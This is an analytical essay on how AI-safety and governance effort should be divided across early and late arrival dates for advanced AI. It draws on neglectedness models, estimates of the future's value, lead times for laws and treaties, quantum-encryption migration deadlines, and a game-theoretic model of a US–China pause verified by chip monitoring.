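Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI risk should focus on early arrival, partly because few others are working on it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this argument. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work therefore raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the time the answer is needed. If AI comes early, x is smaller, so an extra year of work adds more.

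The model compares work on AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of early-focused work ÷ value of late-focused work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (late resources ÷ early resources)

Relevance measures how well people can tell today what will be useful. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. By these estimates, work focused on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work focused on late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. But the estimates varied so much that combining the lowest for each input gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

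The same reasoning applies over shorter periods. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people at technical AI safety organisations grows by 21% a year. If that continued, the total amount of safety work done by the end of 2035 would be 4.6 times the total by the end of 2027. An hour of work today would then add 4.6 times as much to the chance of success if advanced AI arrived in 2027 as it would if advanced AI arrived in 2035.

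This estimate leaves out companies and governments that may start working on safety later. Including them would make the early advantage larger. But a commenter on the growth analysis estimates that capabilities research is growing faster than safety research, at 30–40% a year. If so, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by roughly half by 2035, and safety might be more neglected if advanced AI comes late. Which comparison is right depends on whether making AI safe is a fixed problem that accumulated work eventually solves or one that grows with the industry.

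Early arrival is also easier to plan for. If AI arrives in 2028, planners probably already know which companies will build it, what methods they will use and which politicians will be in office. Greenblatt also expects people to think more practically about a danger that is close.

Early arrival is probably riskier, but that doesn't necessarily make extra effort worth more in that case, because effort does the most good where the outcome is in doubt. If a piece of work multiplies the odds of avoiding a catastrophe by 1.2, it raises a 50% chance to about 55%, but a 10% chance only to about 12% and a 90% chance only to about 92%.

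| Chance of avoiding catastrophe without the work | Increase from the work |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.9 |

The Forecasting Research Institute survey gives a 10% risk with rapid progress and a 2% risk with slow progress. With those figures, extra effort does almost five times as much good if AI comes early. A pessimist who gives humanity a 5% chance if AI comes early and a 20% chance if it comes late should conclude that extra effort does over three times as much good if AI comes late. Delaney makes both points, calling the optimist's strategy "firefighting" and the pessimist's "playing to your outs".

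The survey's figures also show how early AI may arrive in catastrophic futures. If the invented forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% for arrivals up to the end of 2030 and 2% for later ones, half of the total risk comes from arrivals before February 2030, the 23rd percentile of the forecast. Delaney guesses that the median catastrophic future may be around the 20th percentile for people who think catastrophe is unlikely.

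### What more time would bring

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that work today does not affect how much work other people do later, while his second assumes that it does. If early researchers attract and train later ones, adding 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to the total at every later date. The extra chance of success is then the same whenever AI arrives, and the early advantage from neglectedness disappears. With the median estimates, late-focused work in this model is about 1.5 times as valuable as early-focused work. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the models, and that there is a weak case for more early-focused work than people were doing in 2015.

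Money can grow in the same way. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. A fund that grew by 15% a year would be 3.1 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, which would reduce the early advantage from 4.6 to about 1.5. At 25% growth, 2035 would have the advantage.

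The latest additions to this money may come too late if advanced AI arrives very early. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees who might also donate cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for part of the money. If AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, AI safety groups would have only a few months to turn any new donations into staff and projects.

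Late arrival poses a different problem, because much of this wealth depends on AI companies doing well. Forethought notes that a longer wait makes it more likely that progress stalls and share prices crash, or that new companies overtake today's leaders. Donors who assume steady growth may therefore have much less to spend in 2035 than they expect.

More time might also make money easier to use. Human researchers take years to train, but once an AI system can do their job, donors could pay for thousands of copies. Forethought expects the period when donors could do this to last longer if AI arrives later, because progress after the automation of AI research would probably be slower.

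### How good is the future that effort protects?

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good. A Forethought note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor adds this consideration to the debate and compares three dates for the full automation of AI research.

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, a leading American company very likely builds it, and better software drives a rapid jump in AI ability. The world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreement on such systems and little government investment in safety. Safety organisations have money they cannot spend in time.

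If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2035, the developer will probably still be American, but may be a different company or a government project, and China has a substantial chance of leading. Society will have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level.

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers will have had twenty more years to learn and raise money, but they may have few good ways to spend that money if the field is crowded or the important work is in China.

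The note then separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, and the future would be worth 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 if it does. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Raising the value of that future by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, which is four times as much. The choice between the two also depends on which is easier to achieve.

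Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of the future at each date by assuming that nearly all possible value lies in a near-best future, then multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the main ways to miss it. Each chance is conditional on having avoided the earlier dangers.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
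| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The fifth factor is the chance of a near-best future once society has avoided all these failures. They assume it is the same at every date and set it to 1, so it does not affect the comparison.

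In her first row, Taylor puts a 10% chance on China gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals for 2027, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. She puts an 85% chance on the United States gaining that advantage, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding these outcomes. By 2045, her chance of Chinese dominance rises to 50%, while the coup risk under American dominance falls to 7%. Very early arrival therefore raises the risk that a small group seizes power in a rush, while very late arrival makes an authoritarian state more likely to lead.

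In these estimates, the future is worth most if AI arrives in 2035. By MacAskill's numbers, it is worth 1.54 times as much as in the 2027 case and 1.58 times as much as in the 2045 case. By Taylor's numbers, the ratios are 1.29 and 1.93. However, Taylor's printed factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, which would reduce her 1.93 to about 1.75.

The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes almost entirely from the last two factors, values and reflection. Without them, the ratio would be only 1.04 for Taylor and 1.06 for MacAskill. These two factors also have the least evidence behind them. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

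Taylor and MacAskill describe the note as rough. Before making the estimate, they thought the future would probably be better with later arrival because a 2027 arrival seemed so chaotic, but they had not fully appreciated how much a stronger China would matter. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. A reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States should lose its lead. The note gives some reasons, including China's efforts to make its own chips and its strength in industrial production, but doesn't explain how these lead to a 50% chance of Chinese dominance by 2045. If that chance is too high, late arrival is better than the estimate suggests.

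### How much better must early work be?

Effort to prevent a takeover is worth more if aimed at 2027 than at 2035 when

risk reduction in 2027 ÷ risk reduction in 2035 > (probability of 2035 ÷ probability of 2027) × (value of the future in 2035 ÷ value in 2027)

Suppose a planner thinks advanced AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027. The right-hand side is then 2 × 1.29, or about 2.6, with Taylor's numbers, and 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1, with MacAskill's. If the planner's work would cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, it would be worth more in the 2027 case only if it cut the risk there by more than about 2.6 points on Taylor's numbers or 3.1 points on MacAskill's.

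The hour of safety work that does 4.6 times as much good in 2027 easily passes this test. The donor whose fund grows by 15% a year fails it, with an advantage of only 1.5, but would be close to the threshold if the two dates were equally likely. This rough calculation agrees with Forethought's note, which recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on the early part of a two-to-ten-year range, because skilled people are scarcest if AI comes soon. It recommends that funders aim closer to 2035, when organisations will have had time to grow.

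The probabilities of early and late arrival can easily outweigh every other consideration. Someone who accepted the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues might think advanced AI is ten times as likely to arrive in 2027 as around 2035. They should then aim for 2027 unless their work would cut the risk at least six to eight times as much if AI arrived around 2035. Forethought published its note in January, months before that forecast.

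For work on the quality of the future, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios where advanced AI arrives around 2045. People are more likely to avoid a takeover if they have longer to study the problem and if progress after automation is slow enough for trusted, weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. However, today's models learn from human writing and so may absorb human values unusually well, and later systems may not.

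It is less clear whether people could improve the future more if AI came late. They would understand the problems better. But people concerned about safety now have influence because they work in or with the leading companies, and they would probably lose that influence if governments took over AI development or if it moved to China.

### Which governance work suits which date?

According to Delaney, policy work inside AI companies can have an effect even if AI arrives very soon, US government policy matters at almost any arrival date, and policy in China and in middle powers (influential countries other than the US and China) matters more if AI arrives later. Forethought adds that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Teaching students, or helping candidates win state office and later rise to more powerful positions, has an effect only after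 years.

| Kind of work | Arrival date at which it has most leverage |
|---|---|
| Safety rules and procedures inside AI companies | Very early |
| Plans that use existing safety techniques | Early |
| US government policy | Almost any date |
| Policy in middle powers and China | Mid-2030s or later |
| Training students and supporting junior politicians | Mid-2030s or later |

Preventing coups does not fit Forethought's general advice. In its note, Forethought counts coup prevention as work on the quality of the future, which it thinks does most good around 2045. But Taylor's numbers imply that the chance of an American coup is about 19% if AI arrives in 2027 (85% × 22%) and about 2.5% if it arrives in 2045 (35% × 7%). A law that cut the risk by a tenth would therefore prevent nearly eight times as much of it if AI arrived in 2027. Even allowing for a better chance of avoiding takeover later,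 a law requiring several people to approve changes to a powerful AI system's loyalties is probably worth more if AI arrives early.

Some work should wait because AI may soon make it much easier. *Which questions can't we punt?* predicts that AI will eventually multiply humanity's capacity for AI strategy research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years (with a range of 1.5 to 15). Work done today on questions that can wait until then will add little. The essay therefore advises against designing legal systems now for living alongside superintelligent agents, but says it may be worth designing ways to govern weaker systems. It makes an exception to waiting for questions that need many years of thought, however many researchers there are.

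A treaty banning superintelligence cannot wait for that help, but it may also have little effect if AI arrives very early. Delaney observes that some international agreements need many steps done in sequence, which more staff cannot speed up. A treaty that cannot be ready by 2028 does no good if AI arrives in 2027, however bad that arrival would be.

The same applies to national politics. Delaney suggests that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to adopt AI safety rules, which would make work aimed at later arrival more politically viable. If planners are sure that no federal licensing law can pass before 2029, such a law has no leverage over earlier arrivals, and they should exclude those arrival dates from the forecast when setting its deadline. For the invented forecaster, the tenth percentile then moves from the end of 2028 to the end of September 2029, and the median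 from the end of 2032 to March 2034. State laws and company rules could still be adopted before 2029, so their deadlines should reflect the chance of an earlier arrival.

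## Can an early deadline still be met, given how long governance takes?

A law that takes six years to prepare cannot be ready in two, whichever percentile its drafters target. Work has to start no later than the target date minus the lead time. For the hypothetical forecaster, whose tenth percentile is the end of 2028, a measure with a two-year lead time has to start by the end of 2026, and one with a four-year lead time had to start by the end of 2024.

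Both the target and the lead time are uncertain. If a two-year measure has an even chance of needing a third year and work starts at the end of 2026, the chance that AI arrives before the measure is ready is 16%, the average of 10% if it finishes on time and 22% if it is late. To get back to 10%, planners would have had to start eight months earlier, at the end of April 2026. This is more than the expected delay of six months because a delay pushes the measure into 2029, when arrival is twice as likely as in 2028.

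The lead time may also depend on how fast AI advances. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recalls the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes it. If so, lead times will shrink in futures where AI advances fastest, at least for measures already drafted. But AI companies that grow quickly can also lobby harder and sooner.

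### How long similar measures took

The table shows the time from the start of formal work to the date the main duties applied. The last two columns use the invented forecast.

| Measure | Work began – took effect | Lead time | Latest start to be ready by the end of 2028 | Chance that AI arrives first if work starts at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, reporting on powerful AI models | October 2023 – January 2024 | 3 months | September 2028 | 1% |
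| California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) | January 2025 – January 2026 | 1 year | end of 2027 | 4% |
| New START, US–Russian nuclear arms treaty | April 2009 – February 2011 | 1 year 10 months | February 2027 | 9% |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | December 1986 – July 1989 | 2 years 7 months | May 2026 | 17% |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 – August 2025 | 4 years 4 months | August 2024 | 36% |
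| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | April 2021 – December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 8 months | April 2022 | 53% |
| First US standards for quantum-resistant encryption | December 2016 – August 2024 | 7 years 8 months | April 2021 | 57% |
| START, US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty | June 1982 – December 1994 | 12 years 6 months | June 2016 | 70% |

President Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on their most powerful models. The deadline could be that short because the order relied on a law already in force, the Defense Production Act. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

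The quickest statute and the quickest treaty both built on earlier work. California's governor had vetoed a broader AI bill in September 2024, so the legislature already knew the arguments when it took up SB 53. New START's negotiators could reuse definitions, inspection methods and trained inspectors from START, which had been in force for fifteen years. START itself took more than twelve years, and a first treaty on AI would have no such groundwork to reuse.

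The table also leaves out measures that governments never finished. The UN General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and countries have still not negotiated one. An average of completed measures therefore underestimates the lead time, and planners should also allow for some chance that the measure never arrives.

### When the early date is out of reach

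Suppose a treaty on superintelligence could not bind anyone before late September 2030. By then, the invented forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI has already arrived. As with the federal licensing law that could not pass before 2029, the treaty's drafters should set those futures aside and plan for the other 70%. A tenth of 70% is 7%, so the tenth percentile of the remaining forecast is the 37th percentile of the original one, or early June 2031. In general, if c is the chance that AI arrives before a measure could possibly take effect, and q is the percentile the planner wants, the target in the original forecast is

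c + (1 − c) × q

A planner who treats a missed treaty as one fixed loss would instead use the hazard-rate rule. That rule needs no such correction because hazard rates already exclude cases where AI arrived earlier.

Planners should account for early arrivals when a measure would still help if it came late. Suppose an inspectorate cannot open before September 2030. It could still catch models built after a 2029 arrival, so its planners should keep those futures in the calculation. The best opening date, the end of 2028, is out of reach, so they should open it as soon as they can.

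If a government set the deadline for its whole programme by the treaty, there would be a 30% chance that it had nothing in place in time. The table shows that it can avoid this by dating each measure separately, based on the measure's lead time and the harm a delay would do. A reporting order could be working by spring 2027 and a state law by the end of that year, while negotiators aim for a treaty in 2031.

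These quick measures are weaker. Under a reporting rule, officials learn that a company is training a dangerous model but don't gain the power to stop it, and no state law binds China. Someone who believes only a treaty can prevent a takeover will expect little protection if dangerous AI arrives early, even if every quick measure is in place on time. That person would do better to shorten the treaty's lead time by doing now the parts that don't need a political decision.

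### Encryption and the quantum computer

Nobody knows when a quantum computer large enough to break much of the encryption that protects the internet will exist, but governments have already published dates for replacing the vulnerable methods. These methods rely on mathematical problems that such a computer could solve but ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the planning problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. There is a problem if

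x + y > z

Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. An organization must therefore finish migrating to new encryption at least x years before such a computer exists, where x is the number of years its data must stay secret. A hospital system that must protect records for ten years and finishes its migration at the end of 2035 is safe only if no such computer exists before the end of 2045.

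Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, can usually wait longer than encryption. A forger needs the quantum computer at the moment of the forgery, so x is close to zero for most signatures.

Official plans have mostly settled on 2035. A May 2022 US national security memorandum set the goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by that year. A November 2024 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal encryption standards, would discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2025 that organisations should finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and complete the work by 2035. The European Union's June 2025 roadmap asks member states to start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses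 by the end of 2030 and cover as many other uses as feasible by 2035.

In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 experts how likely it was that a quantum computer able to break a standard 2,048-bit key within a day would exist within ten years. The average estimate was between 19% and 34%, depending on whether they read the experts' answers cautiously or generously. That put 2035 near the 20th percentile on one reading and the 35th on the other. Under the cost-ratio rule, a 2035 deadline would imply that being a year late is two to four times as bad as being a year early.

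The 2022 memorandum set its date by what was feasible, and lead times explain 2035 at least as well as any forecast does, so the date does not show that governments weighed the costs and chose that ratio. NIST says that computer systems have historically taken 10 to 20 years to absorb a new encryption standard. The first quantum-resistant standards appeared in August 2024, so 2035 is near the early end of that range. The risk is higher for long-lived secrets, because the hospital's plan fails if the machine arrives before 2046, which is more likely than its arriving before 2035.

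The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break encryption then fell, but the deadlines did not change. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million quantum bits. In May 2025, Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than one million, though the machine would need almost a week instead of eight hours. The EU roadmap, published a month later, still ended in 2035. The US also kept its target date, but an executive order that month removed one means of meeting it, an earlier instruction that federal agencies buy quantum-resistant products once these were widely available.

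The comparison makes AI planning look easier than it is. The US government could estimate the cost of moving federal systems outside national security to new encryption, about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, and replacing encryption early does not delay medical research. Planners also knew what the new technology would threaten. Even with these advantages, choosing standards alone took almost eight years.

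### The dates in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote a plan for AI with calendar dates, which Gan (2026) sets out in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. In the group's scenario without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030.

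The deal depends on tracking chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would control new supply, find the existing chips and move them to data centres both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The monitoring devices need another one to two years of development. If engineers started only after the two presidents had agreed, a 2029 deal could not work until 2030 or 2031.

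A 2029 deal is late by its authors' own forecasts. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that forecast, there is about a 50% chance that full automation would come before even a deal signed on the first day of 2029. A month later, Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually every task was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update. The group has since moved its dates earlier. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues put the median for such AI close to the end of 2027, a year before the earliest a 2029 deal could be signed.

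These forecasts can be compared with the plan's no-deal path because both assume that nobody slows development. Even if full automation comes first, a deal in 2029 would still precede superintelligence, which arrives in 2030 on that path. If coding automation came in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median in the spring, Gan's 18-month step to AI that beats top experts would finish around the end of 2029. The plan's dates therefore roughly fitted the middle of Kokotajlo's spring forecast, but they are late by the group's November forecast, and the plan has no version for the early tail.

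Kokotajlo and colleagues give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Axios' *First look* lists political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. A commenter on the plan's announcement doubted that politicians would adopt the necessary view by 2028, because most treat AI and China as separate subjects. The commenter also thought that a government alarmed enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies, but could not find this possibility among the plan's scenarios.

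Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. The proposed steps include limits on how much computing power companies may spend on research, chip tracking, and whistleblower protections. Starting with these steps is a sensible response to the lead-time problem because none of them requires another country's agreement. Kokotajlo also argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow both countries.

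In Gan's model, the leading country starts six months ahead, and the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, this source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. If policy halved the rate at which ideas spread, the leader could pause for about 15 months. A government that pauses alone therefore has about a year to reach an agreement with its rival. New START took almost twice as long, even though its negotiators had an earlier treaty to work from.

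The form of the domestic rule matters too. In the model, an unrestrained race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing power into safety work, the chance falls to 29%. A monthly ceiling on risk instead raises it from 80% to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when its AI is most dangerous, and lets the unrestrained rival catch up. These figures assume that the first country to reach the top level ends the danger from the other. If the second country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance of catastrophe with the 12-month pause is 94%.

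### What happens to an agreement as time passes

Chip factories keep working during a pause, so a country that cheats later has more chips and catches up faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months while both countries hold their AI at a fixed level. In the main example, a follower that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader. If it complies for two years first, it needs only 5.74 months.

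Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to comply. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating undetected. If inspectors catch the cheating before the follower catches up, the countries end up in an open race. If p is the chance of that happening, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which equals 2.5 when p is about 32%. Inspectors therefore need at least about a 32% chance of catching the cheating in time, which takes more monitoring as the available time shrinks.

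| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Neither country will pay for the monitoring after month 18.9, when the last column falls below 1.0, the value of an open race. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, this limit comes earlier, at month 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit comes later, at month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, moves the limit to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore worth more.

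Plan A needs its pause to last five years. But Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the month in Gan's result is not a forecast of how long a treaty would survive. The result also depends on what a cheater gains by getting ahead. In the model, the leader can pause for 36 months while the follower cheats, restart on schedule and still be first to reach AI that beats top experts. So if only arriving first matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

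In another respect, the model overstates how well the agreement would work. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheats anyway goes undetected 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring at the start, which in the example costs more than three times what either would be willing to pay. Gan also counts only the expense of inspections, but the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can endanger a country's security.

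Gan does not model a delay in signing directly, but several results are relevant. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader that is still six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months. These two countries cannot reach an agreement at the standard monitoring cost, but one becomes possible if monitoring costs half as much. The United States would probably face a similar situation if it postponed a deal until China had closed the gap in chips. Growth in computing power before signing should have a similar effect to growth afterward.

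In Plan A, Kokotajlo wants other countries and companies to catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the strongest AI. But in Gan's model, rivals who are closer in capability have less time to respond to a secret advance. Closing the gap is compatible with leaving enough time to respond only if monitoring becomes cheap first, which is another reason to develop the devices early.

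Signing at once can fail as well. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the full scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after discovering that the follower has cheated. The follower knows this, so the threat of a race doesn't deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the danger of a race falls enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation has so little advantage over racing that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

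If the deal collapsed after several years, the countries might race with ten or a hundred times as many chips as when they signed. Kokotajlo's remedy, in Plan A, is to destroy the data centres they built in the meantime. After an open break, this would return both sides to roughly their original positions. It helps less against secret cheating, because the cheat can use the new chips until somebody notices.

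## Can a plan be hedged across early and late arrival?

A reporting order that works by spring 2027 would protect people if AI arrives early, while a treaty that cannot bind anyone before late 2030 would help only if AI arrives later. A government with limited staff and political support has to decide how to divide its effort between them. The best split depends partly on how useful work aimed at one case would be in the other.

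The scores below are invented and show how much good each plan does, out of 10.

| Plan | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Early-dated | 10 | 6 |
| Late-dated | 2 | 10 |

If p is the chance of early arrival, the early plan's expected score is 10p + 6(1 − p) and the late plan's is 2p + 10(1 − p). The early plan is better when

p > 4 / (4 + 8) = 1/3

In the formula, 4 is the loss from choosing the early plan when AI comes late (10 − 6), and 8 is the loss from choosing the late plan when AI comes early (10 − 2). The formula has the same form as the cost-ratio rule.

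If early work carried over better and the early plan scored 8 in the late case, the threshold would fall to 2 / (2 + 8), or one in five. The invented forecaster gives a 22% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. If "early" means by then, a planner who trusts that forecast should pick the late plan if the early plan scores 6 in the late case, and the early plan if it scores 8. Two planners who agree on the forecast can therefore choose different plans because they disagree about how well early work keeps its value.

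### Does early work carry over better than late work?

In a reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt expected work focused on early arrival to transfer fairly well in most areas and to do little harm if AI comes late. Work focused on late arrival seemed to him to transfer less well. How well each kind of work transfers affects how likely early arrival must be for the early plan to be the better choice. If the late plan scored 6 instead of 2 in the early case, that chance would have to be above one half.

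Few people have put numbers on transfer. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled how fast donors should spend. They guessed that technical research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI methods change, and that influence over AI developers loses half its value every 2.8 years because other companies may overtake the ones that listened.

On those guesses, research finished at the end of 2026 would keep about 76% of its value at the end of 2035, while influence won at the end of 2026 would keep about a tenth. Suppose the early plan's late-case score, originally 10, fell in the same proportion. A plan consisting of research would then be worth choosing if the chance of early arrival were above 23%, and a plan consisting of influence only if it were above 53%.

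The guesses are weak, and Cook spent only about five minutes on some of them. Cook and Corlouer thought that between 1% and 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, and the 3% a year matches the favourable end, 30%. At the 1% end, research would have about a third of its value left by 2035, which raises the threshold for the research plan to 45%.

Greenblatt's claim is therefore more convincing for technical research than for governance work, much of which relies on access to particular officials and executives. Ord expects a 2035 arrival to come two presidential terms after the current one, when there may be different leading companies, double-digit unemployment and a public far more willing to regulate. He recommends putting less effort into approaches that fit only today's world, and being slower to compromise one's values to please the people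 now in charge.

Early-focused work can also do harm if AI comes late. Another reader of the essay complained that Anthropic and others justify building more advanced systems by saying that AGI may come soon and a careful company should be at the front. If AGI was not about to arrive, acting on that reasoning would have brought it closer. Warning the public about AGI's power might similarly prompt a government to start its own AGI project. An early plan that scored −2 in the late case would need a 60% chance of early arrival to be the better choice.

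Work planned for late arrival may be more useful than it seems if AI arrives early. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on an effective altruism forum, criticises people who treat a project as worthless unless they can finish it by the median date, and recommends counting the good a project does over its whole life. A testing laboratory that plans to open fully in 2032 can examine its first models in 2028, but a treaty protects nobody until countries sign it.

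Planners can sometimes make work on a late-arrival plan more useful if AI arrives early by changing the order of the steps. For example, a treaty team could develop chip-tracking devices before drafting legal text. If AI arrives in 2029, a government could use the devices domestically, whereas legal drafts alone would be of little use. This kind of hedge can add little work, because the team needs to do both tasks anyway.

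### Ord's case for a portfolio

Splitting effort between the two plans does not automatically help. If half the effort produced half of each plan's score, a split would score 6 in the early case and 8 in the late one. These are the averages of the two plans' scores, so a split could never beat the better plan.

A split can be the best choice if the first half of the effort produces most of the benefit. For example, a split that scored 8 in the early case and 9 in the late one would be best for any chance of early arrival between 14% and 60%. That range covers a lot of disagreement among forecasters, which is the main reason to hedge.

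Ord believes that governments, universities and civil society hedge too little against early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety make the opposite mistake, hedging heavily against it and perhaps even betting on it. Ord isn't certain of this, because nobody has a full picture of the work under way. One reader of the essay disagreed, arguing that many researchers working on problems other than AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want) assume, without saying so, that there is plenty of time, and almost never ask how they would solve those problems if there weren't.

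In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord returned to the example of the town beside a volcano. If an eruption may come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it has no time to build anything. If the eruption may be ten years away, the town should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. The evacuation plan costs little and is ready soon, so it takes little money or time away from the earthworks.

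Ord thinks a government, or the safety community as a whole, should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, so that individuals can specialise instead of each having to hedge. Someone who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might come first. Countries may face the same choice. Ord sees no point in Europe starting its own project if AI is two years away, but thinks such a project could be the most important thing to do if AI is ten years away.

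Some useful ideas also take years to find. The United States and the Soviet Union could show that they had destroyed nuclear bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes would see the pieces. Ord argues that people who have spent less than a day thinking about how to check compliance with an AI agreement should not conclude that it is impossible.

### A book that takes five years

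Ord's main example of slow work is writing a book, which takes about five years from planning to reaching readers. Ord gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

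The 80% figure depends heavily on the forecast. For the invented forecaster, who gives a 42% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, a book started at the end of 2026 keeps 58% of its value. On the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, it would probably keep less than half. Ord told Wiblin in July that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this would still be a small loss if the project would do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative.

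The calculation also counts the book's full value even if AI arrives the day after the book has found its readers. If the book instead does the same amount of good in each of the ten years after the end of 2031, and stops doing good when AI arrives, it keeps only about 37% of its value for the invented forecaster. It would then have to be roughly 2.6 times as good as a project that has its full effect within a year.

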